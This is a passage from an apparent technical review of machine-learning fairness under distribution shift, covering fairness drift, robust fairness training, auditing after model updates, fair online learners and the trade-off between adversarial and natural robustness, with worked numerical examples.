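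That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because they support it with slopes and examples rather than a correlation coefficient, and each dataset has only two later periods to compare. They also found that large, uneven drift in important features tends to go with more unfairness. In the university course, differential drift reached 0.20 and one fairness gap reached 28 points, whereas in the fraud data differential drift stayed near 0.03 and the models showed little unfairness. So the size of drift does seem to provide some information about unfairness, at least when the differences are large.

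The Jensen–Shannon distance failed to predict direction because it measures how much a distribution has moved but not which way. The distance can be the same whether women's incomes rise or fall by a given amount, but a bank would approve more women if their incomes rose and fewer if they fell. Deho and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that the link between features and outcomes stayed the same, which is doubtful for university courses in 2020.

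Their other main finding, which does not depend on the drift measure, is that none of the 22 models stayed both fair and accurate across all datasets and measures. In the other university course, the disparate impact remover with boosted decision trees had the largest gap in approval rates on the original data and the smallest in 2020. Anyone choosing a method by its gap on the original data would have rejected the one that later did best. The prejudice remover was relatively robust, especially on the fraud data, but an earlier comparison that Deho and colleagues discuss had found that methods that adjust finished decisions were more robust.

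### Ten years of surgical patients

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) has the longest record, covering 1,739,666 surgical cases over 11 years at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its random forest models, trained on data from 2013, predicted which patients would die, develop pneumonia or return to hospital within 30 days of surgery. The study checked the models for gaps by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

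Gaps between groups changed over time in the original models and in versions that the researchers updated to keep overall performance steady. Updating affected overall performance more than it affected the gaps. An update could widen a stable gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged. When the gaps were drifting, updates restored fairness in some cases and worsened it in others. Updating a model only to maintain average performance therefore cannot be relied on to repair a gap, and this problem is constant for learners that update with every new case.

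### Methods borrowed from robustness

Some researchers try to train models that stay fair even when the data change in unforeseen ways. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, trained neural networks on the Adult Income dataset, census data from before 1996, and tested them on census data from 2014 and 2015. They also trained networks to predict gender from 10,000 photographs of young celebrities in CelebA, with "chubby" as the protected attribute, and tested them on older faces and on heavily compressed images of young ones.

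The table gives the gap in false-positive rates plus the gap in false-negative rates, in percentage points. LAFTR resembles adversarial debiasing but is designed to remove information about the group from the network's internal representation of each person. CUMA is the method Wang and colleagues propose.

| Training | Adult, before 1996 | Adult, 2014 | Adult, 2015 | CelebA, young | CelebA, older | CelebA, compressed |
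|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.45 | 14.28 | 14.65 | 37.42 | 40.52 | 43.01 |
| LAFTR | 11.96 | 13.95 | 14.80 | 31.02 | 35.88 | 37.46 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5.92 | 8.25 | 10.16 | 33.25 | 36.54 | 35.86 |
| CUMA | 4.77 | 6.33 | 8.20 | 31.52 | 33.26 | 33.12 |

By 2015, LAFTR was no longer fairer than ordinary training on the census data. Adversarial debiasing kept about half of its fairness advantage, or less if its 2015 gap was 12.35, a figure Wang and colleagues give elsewhere. The ordinary model's gap barely changed, so the fairness lost was mainly what the two methods had added. The shift in the data is large. Two decades of inflation had made $50,000 a much more common income, so the same cut-off no longer identified the same kind of earner.

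CUMA, short for curvature matching, is based on the idea that two groups can have the same average loss but differ in how quickly that loss grows when something changes. Suppose each group's loss starts at its minimum and rises by ½ × c × d² after a displacement d, where c is the curvature. If c is 1 for men and 4 for women, a displacement of 0.5 adds 0.125 to men's loss and 0.5 to women's, so a model that was fair before the change becomes unfair.

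Wang and colleagues measure curvature by how fast the loss gradient changes as the network's weights move. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so they move the weights a little in the direction of the gradient's signs and compare the gradients before and after. Training then minimizes

prediction loss − α × (adversary's loss) + γ × (distance between the groups' curvature distributions).

The middle term is the usual adversarial fairness penalty, and the last one pushes the groups to be equally sensitive to change.

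On the compressed images, LAFTR's gap grew by 6.4 points and CUMA's by 1.6. But the gap for adversarial debiasing, which has no curvature term, grew by only 2.6. Each test set held 1,000 faces, so a difference of about a point could be due to chance. On the census data, CUMA's gap grew by 3.4 points by 2015, more than LAFTR's 2.8, but CUMA remained the fairest method because it started with the smallest gap. CUMA's gap on compressed faces was still very large, at 33 points, so a model whose fairness changes little under a shift may still be quite unfair.

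Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, perturb the weights directly. They argue that for any shift in the data, some change to a network's weights would have the same effect on its loss. A network whose predictions barely respond to small weight changes should therefore also cope with small shifts. For each group, their method, robust fairness regularization (RFR), looks for the weight change within a radius ρ that raises the group's average prediction most, and penalizes that rise. The full objective is

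prediction loss + λ × (gap in average predictions + worst rise for men + worst rise for women).

Like adversarial training, the method trains the model against the worst case within a set limit, but it perturbs the model's weights instead of a person's data. It approximates the worst case with one extra gradient step. The penalty discourages changes in either group's predictions, even when both groups' predictions move together and the gap between them stays the same, so it may restrict the model more than fairness requires.

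Jiang and colleagues trained on census incomes from 2016 and tested on 2018. The DPD was 1.36 points with RFR, 2.09 with the next best method and 3.26 with ordinary training, while accuracy was almost the same. When they trained on Michigan and tested on California, adversarial debiasing had a lower DPD than RFR (1.04 against 1.35) but was 1.3 points less accurate. RFR's advantage shrank as shifts grew. On artificially shifted versions of Adult Income, its DPD was about half that of adversarial debiasing under the mildest shift (0.44 against 0.83) but higher under the strongest (1.75 against 1.28). Jiang and colleagues attribute this to RFR's one-step approximation, which is accurate only for small changes.

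The third approach gives extra weight to the people for whom the model is least fair. A model can have equal approval rates overall while favouring men among employees and women among the self-employed. If each gap is 10 points and half of each sex is self-employed, the gaps cancel out. If the share of employees in each sex then rises to 70%, the overall approval rate for men becomes 4 points higher than for women. A model with no gap inside either subgroup would have stayed fair.

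Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fairness ROAD*, aim for this kind of local fairness without having to list the subgroups beforehand. An adversary guesses each person's group from the model's prediction. Where the guess is easy, the predictions differ noticeably between groups, so the method puts more fairness pressure there. In the simpler of their two versions, the weight of person i is

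weight = exp(−loss of the guess for i / τ) / (average of the same quantity over i's group).

Suppose a group has two members, and the adversary's loss is 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. With τ = 0.5, their weights are 1.54 and 0.46. With τ = 5, they are 1.06 and 0.94, so the method acts almost like ordinary adversarial debiasing. At τ = 0, the focus shifts from one person to another, and training ends with a model that gives everybody the same prediction. In the full version, called ROAD, a neural network sets the weights so that similar people get similar weights. FAAL, which reweights image classes for adversarial training, uses the same worst-case principle.

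Grari and colleagues repeated the census test, going from Adult Income to data from 2014 and 2015. CUMA was slightly ahead on the original data, but ROAD achieved clearly better combinations of accuracy and equalized odds on the later data. They present these results only as plots of the best combinations each method reached over many settings. A bank would have to choose one setting before it saw the later data, and the plots do not show how well that setting would perform.

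### What a causal model can guarantee

No method, including these three, can guarantee fairness after an arbitrary shift. Singh, Singh and colleagues show in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2021) that finding the best fair classifier for unseen data is impossible in general without assumptions about what may change. They propose stating those assumptions as a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, with an extra variable for the place or period the data come from.

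In the example, a clinic predicts flu from a person's temperature, exposure to the virus and age group. Clinics differ in how they measure temperature and in how many children they see. The graph shows that temperature's link to flu changes from clinic to clinic. Exposure and age group together predict flu equally well everywhere, so the method uses only those two.

In a simulation, a standard classifier lost accuracy as the clinics became more different, while a classifier that didn't use temperature stayed accurate. But dropping temperature made the predictions less fair as measured by equalized odds, probably because they then depended more on age, the protected attribute. Adding a fairness constraint on the original clinic's data restored fairness, and the model stayed both accurate and fair as the shift grew. Singh and colleagues prove that, for some covariate shifts and fairness measures,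 no other model performs better in the worst case.

This guarantee holds for shifts of any size, which is its main advantage over the limits of Chen and colleagues. But it depends on the graph being correct, and it doesn't cover changes that act directly on the outcome. For example, if higher interest rates make people default who would otherwise have repaid, no choice of features preserves the old relationship between the features and repayment.

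Real shifts are often more complicated than either kind of guarantee allows for. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes a study of healthcare models whose fairness did not carry over from development to deployment. The study found these transfers far more complex than the cases fairness research usually considers, and suggests that better algorithms alone will not be enough to preserve fairness.

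### Checking fairness after an update

If fairness cannot be guaranteed in advance, someone has to keep measuring it, and small samples make that difficult. Suppose an auditor finds true-positive rates of 80% among 600 creditworthy men and 70% among 200 creditworthy women. The standard error of this 10-point gap is about 3.6 points. If the bank updates its model and a new audit of the same size finds a 15-point gap, the 5-point increase has a standard error of about 5 points and could easily be due to chance. Running the old and new models on the same applicants usually removes some of this noise. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) tests such comparisons against known changes and warns that a procedure can reach firm conclusions more often but also make more errors.

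A regulator may also want to know which updates a company can make without a fresh audit. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider an auditor who sees a sample of a model's decisions and knows only what type of model will replace it, such as a random forest. The auditor has to estimate the current model's DPD and identify replacements that would leave the DPD unchanged.

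How many decisions the auditor needs depends on how many ways the new type of model can treat the two groups differently. Straight-line classifiers with two features can label three applicants in eight ways. If two of the applicants are women and one is a man, Ajarra and Basu count only 2³ + 3 − 2² − 2¹ = 5 patterns that matter for the gap. The base-2 logarithm of that count, 2.3, is what they call the statistical parity (SP) dimension. It is never larger than the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the usual measure of how much data a type of model needs for learning, which is 3 here. The required sample grows at least in proportion to

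SP dimension / ε²,

where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions. If a type of model is so flexible that its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is infinite, no finite sample is enough.

In their experiments, Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. They write that the error in the estimated DPD stayed below 0.5 points, but in their summary for 1,000 decisions they report errors of 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 on a dataset of student grades. Their theory also assumes that the population stays fixed while the model changes. A replacement model that keeps DPD the same for last year's applicants can still have a different DPD for this year's.

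Continuous monitoring can also catch changes in the population. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, to gaps between subgroups in clinical risk models. CUSUM adds up how far each new reading exceeds its normal level plus an allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With a normal gap of 10 points, an allowance of 2 and a threshold of 5, readings of 13, 14 and 15 add 1, 2 and 3, so the total reaches 6 and triggers the alarm at the third reading. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but raise more false alarms. *KAISEN* presents this as an initial probe, far from a validated tool for hospitals.

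## Can a learner that keeps updating stay both accurate and fair?

A bank that updates its loan model on recent repayments will usually improve its average accuracy, but the average mostly reflects the largest group. *Non-Invasive Fairness in Learning through the Lens of Data Drift* (Yang and Meliou, 2023) treats differences between groups as a kind of drift. If men and women follow different patterns, a learner fits the majority's pattern first and predicts poorly for the minority. Suppose women are a third of applicants, and a change in the economy raises the error rate for one sex by 12 points. The overall error rises by 8 points if that sex is men and by only 4 if it is women. A detector that monitors the overall error will therefore pick up the change among women later, and the update that follows will include half as many new examples of women as it would of men. A separate model for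 women would keep men's data from dominating, but Yang and Meliou warn that such models perform poorly when a group has few records.

A learner's choice of features can also introduce bias. Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Online Decision Trees with Fairness*, studied Hoeffding trees, decision trees that grow as cases arrive. On the Adult Income dataset, the ordinary tree splits first on capital gains, which predict income well but tend to be higher for men. Their fair tree (FAHT) also considers how much each split would reduce the gap in positive outcomes between the sexes, and it splits first on age instead. Zhang returned to fair online classification in *Online and Customizable Fairness-aware Learning* (2025).

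A lender also learns outcomes only for the people it approved. In the invented loan data, it would see outcomes for 730 of the 1,500 applicants. Women make up 33% of applicants but 23% of these records, and the 60 women who would have repaid but were rejected never appear. The lender cannot check equal opportunity from these records, because everyone in them was approved and the recorded true-positive rate is therefore 100% for both sexes, whatever the real gap. Outcomes also arrive late, so an update made today reflects how last year's borrowers behaved.

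### Updating without a fairness aim

In the surgical study *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a drift detector triggered an update when the predicted risks for the whole population no longer matched actual rates. Each update only rescaled the predicted risks. Over ten years, the mortality model was updated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The accuracy gap between men and women grew in all three original models. Updating brought the gap back to near its starting size for readmission, slowed its growth for mortality and made no difference for pneumonia.

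For pneumonia, updating also preserved a gap in accuracy between men and women. Without updates, the gap narrowed because the original model's predicted risks became less accurate for men and stayed about as accurate for women. The updates corrected men's risks more than women's, probably because men accounted for 91% of the operations.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* reports a similar comparison for employment predictions from US Census data, covering 29 states and ten periods. Updating at fixed intervals narrowed the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when records were weighted by how many people each represents. The false-positive rate for Black people rose in both cases.

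Audits of this kind can understate the harm if the original model was fair. The size of a gap cannot be negative, so random error makes a true gap of zero look positive in a sample. In one calculation from the same work, the original model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, audits would show an average increase of only 3 points. Averaging over more periods doesn't remove this error.

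C-SMOTE is a clearer case of a method widening the gap. It adds synthetic examples of the rarer class as it learns, without considering sex. Lammers and colleagues measured a DPD of 31 points on Adult Income, compared with 19 in the data itself, and 12 points on KDD Census, a larger set of income records, compared with 8 in the data. They had shuffled the records, so there was no drift, and the widening came from how the method balanced the classes.

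Updating without a fairness aim therefore has no consistent effect on group disparity, but including one can reduce it. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that, in credit data with a simulated recession, recalibrating by group cut DPD by 2.6 points on average, while the model ranked applicants as well as before.

### A threshold that remembers past decisions

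Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*, built a learner called FABBOO. It uses boosting, in which a series of small models each concentrate on the cases that earlier ones got wrong. In their main tests, the small models are 20 decision trees that replace branches when their performance drops. For each applicant, FABBOO does the following:

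1. It predicts the outcome, using a separate threshold for women.
2. It receives the true label and updates its running estimate of how common each class is.
3. It trains the trees in order, giving more weight to cases that earlier trees misclassified and to cases from the rarer class.
4. It recalculates the gap in approval rates over the whole stream so far. If the gap exceeds a set tolerance, it moves the women's threshold.

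Suppose 25% of recent applicants repaid, and the next one repays too. With the setting used in the main tests, the running estimate of the share who repay becomes 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 100% = 32.5%. The imbalance is this share minus the share who don't repay, or 32.5% − 67.5% = −0.35. The learner therefore divides the later trees' weights for this applicant by 0.65, so the applicant counts about 1.5 times as much.

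To see how the threshold changes, suppose the model has approved 40% of men and 180 of 500 women. Parity would require approving 500 × 0.40 − 180 = 20 more women. FABBOO searches a window of recent women who repaid for those it had rejected, and sorts them by score. If the 20th highest score is 0.46, it lowers the women's threshold from 0.50 to 0.46.

Because the gap is calculated over all decisions so far, closing it can require treating current applicants unequally. To bring women's overall approval rate to 40% after another 100 women apply, the bank would have to approve 60 of them, while approving 40% of men. Iosifidis and colleagues chose this measure because small gaps at each moment can add up over time, but a current applicant might reasonably object to its use.

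FABBOO was tested on nine datasets. Six were ordinary collections in random order, and the other three were ordered by time: loans, New York police records and a synthetic stream with five sudden drifts. The table gives balanced accuracy and cumulative DPD, both in percentage points, for three of the nine.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: DPD | Loans: accuracy | Loans: DPD | Synthetic: accuracy | Synthetic: DPD |
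|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting without fairness | 73.9 | 17.8 | 68.7 | 5.6 | 63.4 | 8.0 |
| C-SMOTE | 78.1 | 32.4 | 69.2 | 3.6 | 67.8 | 26.1 |
| FAHT | 73.1 | 16.8 | 65.6 | −0.3 | 57.2 | 8.3 |
| Relabelling recent data | 72.9 | 23.7 | 66.8 | 52.1 | 62.4 | 15.3 |
| FABBOO, recent gap only | 61.6 | 17.0 | 68.2 | −6.4 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| FABBOO | 76.3 | 0.2 | 66.9 | 3.2 | 68.3 | 0.2 |

On the synthetic stream, FABBOO was both the most accurate and the fairest, so drift adaptation and parity did not conflict there. The result was weaker on the loan data, where FABBOO reduced the gap only from 5.6 points to 3.2 and was about 2 points less accurate than boosting without fairness adjustments. FAHT had a smaller gap on the loans. It had almost no gap on the police records, but it identified only 0.4% of the positive cases there. Iosifidis and colleagues also assume that each true label arrives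 before the next case, which lenders cannot arrange.

### A mixture that grows

*FEAMOE* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2022) adds new models to the old ones. It is a mixture of experts, in which several simple models, the experts, each make a prediction and a "gating" network sets how much weight each prediction gets for a given applicant. If an old expert gives an applicant 0.4, a new one gives 0.8, and the gate weights them at 25% and 75%, the combined score is 0.7. A change that affects only some applicants can then alter the experts that handle them and leave the other experts largely as they were.

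Training starts with one logistic regression optimized only for accuracy. After a fixed number of cases (4,000 in the Adult Income test), FEAMOE adds an expert, raises the weight on each fairness penalty by 0.02 and continues training the whole mixture. The timing does not depend on detecting drift. Sharma and colleagues also tried adding experts when progress on fairness stalled, with good results.

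The penalty for demographic parity is 1 − score for each woman and the score itself for each man. It pushes women's scores up and men's down even after the gap has closed, so its weight has to be chosen carefully. The penalty for equalized odds, as published, is the same for men and women with the same label, so it only adds to the penalty on errors. A third penalty compares how far rejected men and women are from the decision boundary.

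FEAMOE's results depend heavily on how often it adds an expert. The table shows them for Adult Income, where always predicting a low income would be about 75% accurate.

| Cases between new experts | Accuracy | DPD |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.3% | 0.2 points |
| 1,000 | 74.8% | 0.7 points |
| 4,000 | 79.2% | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 83.1% | 14 points |
| No new experts | 77.5% | 26 points |

With an expert every 100 cases, the fairness weights grew so large that the model became useless. An endless stream would eventually cause the same problem at any interval, unless the bank stopped raising the weights.

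To study drift, Sharma and colleagues used US mortgage applications collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They trained one neural network for each year from 2007 to 2017, on 100,000 applications each, and tested them all on data from 2016 and 2017. Networks trained on older data were generally less accurate and less fair. They then gave FEAMOE and a set of neural networks with fairness penalties a single pass through the new data. FEAMOE was more accurate than the networks and had smaller gaps on all three fairness measures, almost regardless of the original model's age.

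The comparison does not include updating without fairness penalties on these data, so it can't show how much the penalties contributed. The label records whether the applicant received a mortgage. This gives every applicant a label, but the model learns to imitate lenders' decisions, and equalized odds treats those decisions as correct.

### Balancing what the learner sees

Lammers and colleagues' method, CFSMOTE, changes the data that reach the learner. It sorts a window of recent cases into four groups by sex and outcome. It first tests each new case by switching the recorded sex. If the prediction changes, the learner doesn't train on that case. When a group's share of the window falls below 24.5%, CFSMOTE creates synthetic members by combining the details of similar real ones, and puts them through the same test.

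Suppose a window holds 400 men who repaid, 270 men who defaulted, 130 women who repaid and 200 women who defaulted. To bring every group to at least 24.5%, CFSMOTE would add about 100 men who defaulted, 240 women who repaid and 170 women who defaulted. Nearly two-thirds of the women who repaid would then be synthetic. These synthetic cases give the group more influence but contain no new information about how it is changing. The shortage of real cases is worst just after a drift, because CFSMOTE then discards the older part of the window and may have to build synthetic cases from as few as ten real ones.

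On Adult Income, CFSMOTE had a DPD of 20 points, compared with 31 for C-SMOTE, and an equal-opportunity difference (EOpp) of 3 points, compared with 12. Its balanced accuracy was 2 points lower. On KDD Census, its EOpp was 1 point, compared with 9 for C-SMOTE, and its accuracy was 1 point higher. The next table compares CFSMOTE with the other fair learners and gives gaps as absolute values, in points.

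| Method | Adult: balanced accuracy | Adult: DPD | Adult: EOpp | KDD: balanced accuracy | KDD: DPD | KDD: EOpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFSMOTE | 79.2 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 83.0 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| FABBOO, aiming for equal opportunity | 78.8 | 18.3 | 1.8 | 80.7 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| FABBOO, aiming for parity | 76.8 | 0.2 | 18.4 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| FAHT | 70.6 | 17.2 | 22.0 | 59.5 | 2.4 | 8.4 |

FABBOO can nearly eliminate either gap on Adult Income but leaves the other at about 18 points. Rivas and Frank found the same conflict in models trained once. FABBOO's separate threshold also makes its predictions depend directly on sex. On a measure of how much switching the recorded sex affects predictions, FABBOO's parity version scored 30% on Adult Income, compared with 3% for CFSMOTE.

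CFSMOTE's ability to handle drift is untested because both datasets were shuffled. Lammers and colleagues say they could not find suitable benchmarks with drift, class imbalance and enough disparity between groups.

### When a fairness requirement improves accuracy

A fairness constraint normally reduces accuracy, but it can improve it when the training data are misleading. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, imagine that the records of a disadvantaged group have lost some of their positive cases. Suppose that 80% of the women whom the best possible model would approve for a loan do repay, but the bank's records keep only a fifth of those who repaid and all of those who defaulted. For every 100 such women, the records then contain 16 who repaid and 20 who defaulted, so an ordinary learner will reject them all.

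Equal opportunity prevents this because rejecting every creditworthy woman would mean rejecting every creditworthy man as well, and the men's records are accurate. The best model still satisfies the constraint on the biased data. The losses are random, so they don't change the share of the remaining creditworthy women whom it approves. Blum and Stangl prove that, with enough data, equal opportunity recovers the best model if

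(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0,

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η is the best model's error rate and β is the share of the group's positive cases that the records keep. With r = 1/3, η = 0.2 and β = 0.2, the result is 0.39, so recovery works. With r = 1/2, η = 0.4 and β = 0.1, it is −0.07, and the constrained learner rejects everyone of both sexes.

Equal opportunity also works when the records wrongly mark some positive cases as negative, under a similar condition. Equalized odds does not, because if the bank recorded a woman's repayment as a default, approving her counts as a false positive. Demographic parity fails with either kind of bias. If half of each group deserves approval but half of the deserving women are missing from the records, the best model approves half of the men in the data but only a third of the women, which violates parity.

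The proof assumes that both groups have the same share of positive cases, that the best model is equally accurate for both, and that its errors are random. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other data distributions and types of model, but still requires the best model to be fair. Blum and Stangl compare their missing cases to selective labels, but a bank's cases are not missing at random. The bank rejected the women its old model rated as risky, and equal opportunity cannot correct for people who are absent from the records.

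*Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) considers a change in the mix of groups. Suppose an ordinary model is wrong about 10% of men and 30% of women, while a fair model is wrong about 18% of each. If 80% of applicants are men, the ordinary model is wrong 14% of the time, so it is more accurate overall than the fair model. If half are men, it is wrong 20% of the time and the fair model is more accurate. The two are equally accurate when men make up (30 − 18)/(30 − 10) = 60% of applicants.

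Maity and colleagues also prove when a fairness constraint recovers the best model for the new population. That model must be fair, and the constraint must be able to cancel out the shift. Requiring equal error rates can cancel any change in the mix of groups. Constraints like equalized odds can do so if the overall share of each label stays the same. For other shifts, a fairness constraint can reduce accuracy even when the best model for the new population is fair.

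They tested this on COMPAS with equalized odds, using four groups defined by sex and race. They resampled the test data to represent the groups equally, keeping the shares of the two labels fixed, as the theory requires. On the resampled data, the fair model was 65.2% accurate and the baseline 63.4%. On the original data, the fair model was slightly less accurate than the baseline, at 66.0% against 66.8%.

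This argument depends on error rates within each group staying the same. A bank can use it when more women start applying, provided the new applicants resemble earlier female applicants. If higher interest rates change which women repay, the 18% and 30% error rates will change, and the bank will need new repayment records to find out which model is better.

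## Does adversarial training help or hurt under natural distribution shift?

To resist false entries, a loan model has to rely more on details that applicants cannot easily change. Some of these may predict repayment only in the old data. Suppose most of a bank's good payers happened to apply at its city branch. The branch is then a spurious feature, because it correlates with repayment in the records but doesn't affect it. Applicants can overstate their income more easily than they can change which branch handled their file, so a model trained against attacks may give the branch more weight. If the bank moves all applications online, the branch no longer predicts repayment and the model becomes less accurate.

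Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can have this effect. This was unexpected because earlier researchers had mostly argued that spurious features make models vulnerable to attack.

### Why a robust model may rely on spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues analyse a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Core features determine the outcome, while spurious features are only correlated with the core ones. If σ² is the model's average squared error without an attack, its average squared error under the worst attack of size ε is

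(1 − 2/π) × σ² + (√(2/π) × σ + ε × ‖θ‖)².

Here ‖θ‖ is the size of the model's weights, defined according to how the attacker is limited. It is the sum of the weights' absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack, the square root of the sum of their squares for an ℓ2 attack, and the largest absolute value for an ℓ1 attack, which limits the total size of all changes.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature usually have the same value. A model can then make similar predictions by giving the core feature a weight of 1 or both features a weight of 0.5. The table shows how far an attack of size 0.3 can move the prediction. In the last column, the spurious feature has three times the scale, so it needs only a third of the weight.

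| Attack | Core feature only | Weight split evenly | Split, larger spurious scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ℓ2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, splitting the weight between two features helps because the attacker has to divide a limited budget between them. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so splitting helps only if the spurious feature has a larger scale.

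Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core features and three spurious ones. Training against stronger ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks shifted weight to the spurious features, but training against stronger ℓ∞ attacks did so only after the researchers scaled those features up. When they then disrupted the link between core and spurious features, performance fell more in models that used both kinds than in models restricted to core features.

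The analysis assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which is roughly true of an object and its background. In many images they overlap, for example when an object's own colour is the spurious feature.

The argument may also apply to tabular data. Rivas and Frank's attacker could not change categorical fields, so adversarial training could have pushed the model to rely more on fields such as occupation, which differ between men and women. This might have contributed to the wider gap in true-positive rates, though their experiment did not test it.

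### Tests with image backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks on ImageNet photographs and altered versions of them. The networks came in two sizes and were trained with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, at five radii each. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so they compared each network's accuracy on the altered images with its accuracy on the originals.

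This ratio was about the same for robust and ordinary networks on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage to whole images. It was lower for robust networks on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects taken in people's homes. This fits the theory, because blurring an image leaves the link between object and background intact, while ObjectNet breaks it. But ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, so background may not explain the whole difference.

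Two artificial datasets isolate the effect of the background by pasting objects onto new scenes. In ImageNet-9, the new background comes from another image of the same class or from an image of a random class. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water, but half of the test images reverse this. The table shows how many robust networks lost more accuracy than an ordinary network when the background no longer matched the object.

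| Dataset | Trained with ℓ2 attacks | Trained with ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the most extreme ℓ2 case, mismatched backgrounds caused a relative drop of 18.9% in an adversarially trained network's accuracy on ImageNet-9, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network. Adversarial training had also left that network with an accuracy of only 56% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, instead of 76%. Some ℓ∞ networks relied less on backgrounds than ordinary ones did. The theory explains why ℓ∞ training might not increase this reliance, but Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain a decrease.

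A spurious feature can improve accuracy under attack while its link to the label holds. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were mostly red and the other five mostly green. When the test images had the same link between colour and class as the training images, networks trained with a stronger link were more accurate under attack. The gain was up to four times the gain without an attack. A bank that tests robustness only on old records could therefore get a good result because of a feature that later stops predicting the label.

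### When perturbation helps

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identify conditions under which the trade-off disappears. Their model has one causal feature, which always matches the label, and one spurious feature, which matches the label with probability ζ. Each feature follows a normal distribution centred at μ when it indicates the positive label and at −μ when it indicates the negative one. A feature's separability is μ² divided by its variance, so high separability means the two cases are easy to tell apart.

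In adversarial training, the attack changes whenever the model does, which makes it hard to analyse. Wang, Pan and Wang use a simpler substitute:

1. Fit the best linear classifier to the original data.
2. Attack this classifier once, shifting every training example by ε towards the wrong label.
3. Fit a second classifier to the shifted data.

They then test both classifiers on unaltered data in which the spurious feature is right only half the time. If both features have a variance of 1 and the classifier gives them weights w₁ and w₂, its accuracy when the spurious feature is wrong is

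Φ((w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. When the spurious feature is right, the minus sign becomes a plus.

Suppose μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2 and ζ = 95%, so the spurious feature is easier to learn and usually right. The first classifier has weights of 1 and 0.89. The fraction is −0.78/1.34 = −0.58, which gives an accuracy of 28.0%. After an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1, the second classifier has weights of 0.90 and 1.13. The fraction becomes −1.36/1.45 = −0.94, and accuracy drops to 17.3%. On data with the original mix, overall accuracy falls only from 94.6% to 94.5%, so a bank that monitored overall accuracy would hardly notice a change.

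The next table repeats the calculation for other values, again with ε = 0.1.

| Causal mean μ₁ | Spurious mean μ₂ | Spurious feature right | Accuracy when it is wrong, original data | Accuracy when it is wrong, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 28.0% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 70% | 74.0% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 77.9% | 79.0% |

The share of each feature's average signal that the attack removes roughly explains these results. In the first row, the causal signal falls from 1 to 0.9, or by 10%. The spurious signal is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 and falls to 1.7, or by 6%, so the second classifier shifts weight to the spurious feature. In the last row, the spurious signal falls from 0.4 to 0.3, or by 25%, so weight shifts to the causal feature.

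Perturbation can therefore help if the spurious link is moderate or the causal feature is easy to learn. In these examples, though, the largest gain is about 1 point and the loss is nearly 11 points. Wang, Pan and Wang also found no consistent gain from ℓ2 attacks.

Wang, Pan and Wang's results broadly agree with those of Moayeri and colleagues on ℓ∞ attacks, but the two theories focus on different properties of a feature. Multiplying a feature by ten makes it harder to attack at a fixed ε but doesn't change its separability. Wang, Pan and Wang kept the variance at 1, so a larger mean increased both the separability and the size of the attack needed to hide the signal. Their calculations therefore cannot show which of the two matters more.

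All of their experiments used a linear classifier on synthetic data with two features, rather than real data, where separability is hard to measure. Adversarial training with a new attack at every step gave much the same pattern as the substitute. But the substitute cannot replace adversarial training as a defence, since training on a fixed set of altered records left Rivas and Frank's network open to new attacks.

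### Worst-group accuracy

When a spurious correlation breaks, the resulting errors are a fairness problem if they fall on a particular group. A common test uses CelebA photographs to predict whether someone has blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that the training data is 44% non-blond women, 41% non-blond men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men. A model can therefore do well on average by treating "male" as evidence against blond hair.

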